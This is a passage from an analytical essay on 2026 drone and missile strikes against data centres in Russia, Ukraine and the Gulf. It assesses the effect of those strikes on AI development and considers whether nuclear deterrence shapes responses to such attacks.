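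Yandex had to stop work at its Sasovo and Vladimir data centres, and the Kaluga strike disabled several modules. These are three of the company's six data centres, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). People couldn't order taxis or open stored files, and some couldn't get into their homes because their digital keys stopped working. Three people told NBC News they could not reach their money for days. Customers in Armenia, Serbia and other countries also complained about Yandex's taxi app. Most services came back within weeks, but RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* says repairs will reportedly take months. Yandex's cloud business later admitted that it could not recover 2.84% of its customers' data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The company blamed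 this partly on customers who had made no backups.

MiroHost lost an entire building, but only about one customer in 20 noticed. Its president told Scientific American, in an interview that Interfax-Ukraine summarised, that the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia in case of an attack. Russian companies had less spare capacity. Nearly 90% of Russia's cloud capacity was already in use, according to industry sources in TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*, and some businesses began moving work to Kazakhstan and Belarus. President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centres to reserve a tenth of their capacity for Russian information services.

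The harm therefore depended at least as much on spare capacity as on the extent of the physical damage. AI training is harder to move than a website because it needs a very large cluster of chips in one place, or in a few places with fast connections between them. Small data centres near users can't do it, as Mint points out in its account of Martin's analysis. But a developer with several large clusters could move its most important project to one that still worked and postpone less urgent research. The move would delay that project by perhaps weeks, while the ruined building might take a year or more to replace.

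No developer of frontier AI is known to have lost a training run to any of these attacks. Yandex, whose models are not at the frontier, came closest. Its centre at Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers on which it trains models such as YandexGPT, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. How much of that equipment survived is unknown. Martin places all three supercomputers in the centres that Ukraine struck. They use Nvidia A100 chips, which are several generations old but hard for Russia to replace because of sanctions. He still expects the strikes to have little effect on the global AI race because Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China.

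Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat models, was another AI target. Reports disagree about the effect of the strike on its Saratov centre. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) treats it as a blow to Russian AI, but Martin says the centre was still under construction, and a Sberbank executive said its services were unaffected. LB.ua reports problems with GigaChat during the October attacks, but even if this is right, problems using a finished chatbot don't show that training of the next one was set back.

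The damaged sites were also small by American standards. Kaluga, which Yandex had called its most powerful data centre in Russia, had a grid connection of 49 megawatts. Project Rainier in Indiana draws about 15 times as much. Drones that disabled a few modules at Kaluga would have stopped only a small part of a site the size of Rainier, unless they hit its power supply.

### Which side had nuclear weapons

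| Attack | Did the attacker have nuclear weapons? | Did the target's side have them? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Amazon in the Gulf, 2026 | No | The Emirates and Bahrain did not; Amazon's home country did | An American strike on an Iranian data centre, by CNN's account |
| United States and Israel on centres in Tehran, 2026 | Yes, both | No | More Iranian attacks on Amazon |
| Russia on centres in Ukraine, 2026 | Yes | No | Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and Sberbank |
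| Ukraine on centres in Russia, 2026 | No | Yes | More Russian strikes on Ukrainian centres |
| Ukraine on Russian bombers, June 2025 | No | Yes | Heavy conventional attacks on Ukrainian cities |

Iran and Ukraine attacked even though they had no nuclear weapons and their opponents did. The American and Russian arsenals did not deter these limited strikes. This fits Snyder's point that a threat of nuclear retaliation for a small attack is hard to believe. But these cases can't test the paradox, which requires each side to be vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons.

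Fear of nuclear retaliation also poorly explains why the United States and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Neither Iran nor Ukraine could have retaliated in kind, although Russia had to consider how Ukraine's nuclear-armed supporters would react. Both nuclear powers had ample conventional means of punishing their opponents, and using nuclear weapons over a data centre would have outraged even friendly governments. The same reasons would apply if the United States or China destroyed one of the other's data centres, and a nuclear response would then also risk nuclear retaliation. A deliberate nuclear response to one such strike therefore seems very unlikely. The strikes offer less reassurance that a conventional war set off by an attack on a data centre would not become nuclear by accident.

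Ukraine's drone attack of 1 June 2025 is a harder test because it damaged part of Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine had smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and launched them near several air bases that held nuclear-capable long-range bombers, including one base in Siberia. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and roughly half of those destroyed. RANE (2025), a risk-analysis company, described the attack as apparently the boldest operation Ukraine had carried out inside Russia. Russia's published doctrine allows for nuclear use after attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need to respond, but in the following days Russia instead fired large numbers of conventional missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities.

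Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine destroyed some of its nuclear-capable bombers, which suggests that the loss of a data centre would be even less likely to bring a nuclear response. This is limited evidence, because most of Russia's ability to retaliate rests on land-based missiles and submarines, which Ukraine had not hit. Russia had also been using the same bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so its leaders could treat the attack as part of the war they were already fighting. They might have reacted very differently if American drones had done the same damage, since the United States could then have attacked the rest of Russia's nuclear forces.

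### What open war changes

All these strikes took place in wars that had already begun, so neither Iran nor Ukraine had to consider whether hitting a data centre would start one. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran one day before it struck Amazon, and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion for more than four years when it hit Yandex.

In the earlier worked example, a 6% chance of conventional war carried an expected loss of 18, which turned an expected gain of 15 from sabotage into a loss of 3. If the war is already under way, the government bears its costs whether or not it attacks the data centre, so sabotage is worth 15 again, less whatever the government might lose if the attack made the war worse. By this reckoning, the same strike could be sensible in wartime but foolish in peacetime.

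War also makes the response hard to measure. American forces were already bombing Iran, so no one can say how much of the bombing was a response to the attacks on Amazon, or whether that response was as restrained as the American strike on an Iranian data centre makes it look. If China destroyed a data centre in Indiana during peacetime, every American military action that followed would be part of the response. The president could not treat the strike as part of an existing conflict, and would probably have to decide within days whether the country was at war.

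The law would also treat a peacetime attack differently. In war, a data centre becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military operations and destroying it brings a definite military advantage, as the legal scholar Kubo Mačák explains in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*. Hosting propaganda accounts is not enough. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI nevertheless thinks strikes like those on Yandex probably break the law. Iran and Russia both claimed that their targets did military work, and outsiders can seldom disprove such a claim because military and civilian customers often share the same servers. An attacker in peacetime could not use this defence and would need to argue that an unfinished AI model was dangerous enough to justify starting a war.

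The historian Phillips OBrien predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026) that all sides will almost certainly target data centres "in conflicts short of war" as governments learn how much depends on them. The bombing of Kyiv and Sasovo does not directly support this prediction, but an incident in Poland might. On 24 September, Polish authorities reported that someone had set fire to a Starlink station in central Poland that served Ukraine, and local officials called it sabotage linked to Moscow.

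Starlink belongs to SpaceX, an American company, and Poland is a NATO member at peace with Russia. If the officials were right, Russia secretly damaged the infrastructure of a company from another nuclear-armed state, on the territory of that state's ally, with no publicly known military reprisal. That would fit the stability-instability paradox better than any of the year's missile and drone strikes. However, this was a single fire, and there is no public proof of who set it. Russia's motive would have been to weaken Ukraine rather than to hold back American technology, and SpaceX could replace a ground station far more easily than an AI developer could replace a large data centre.
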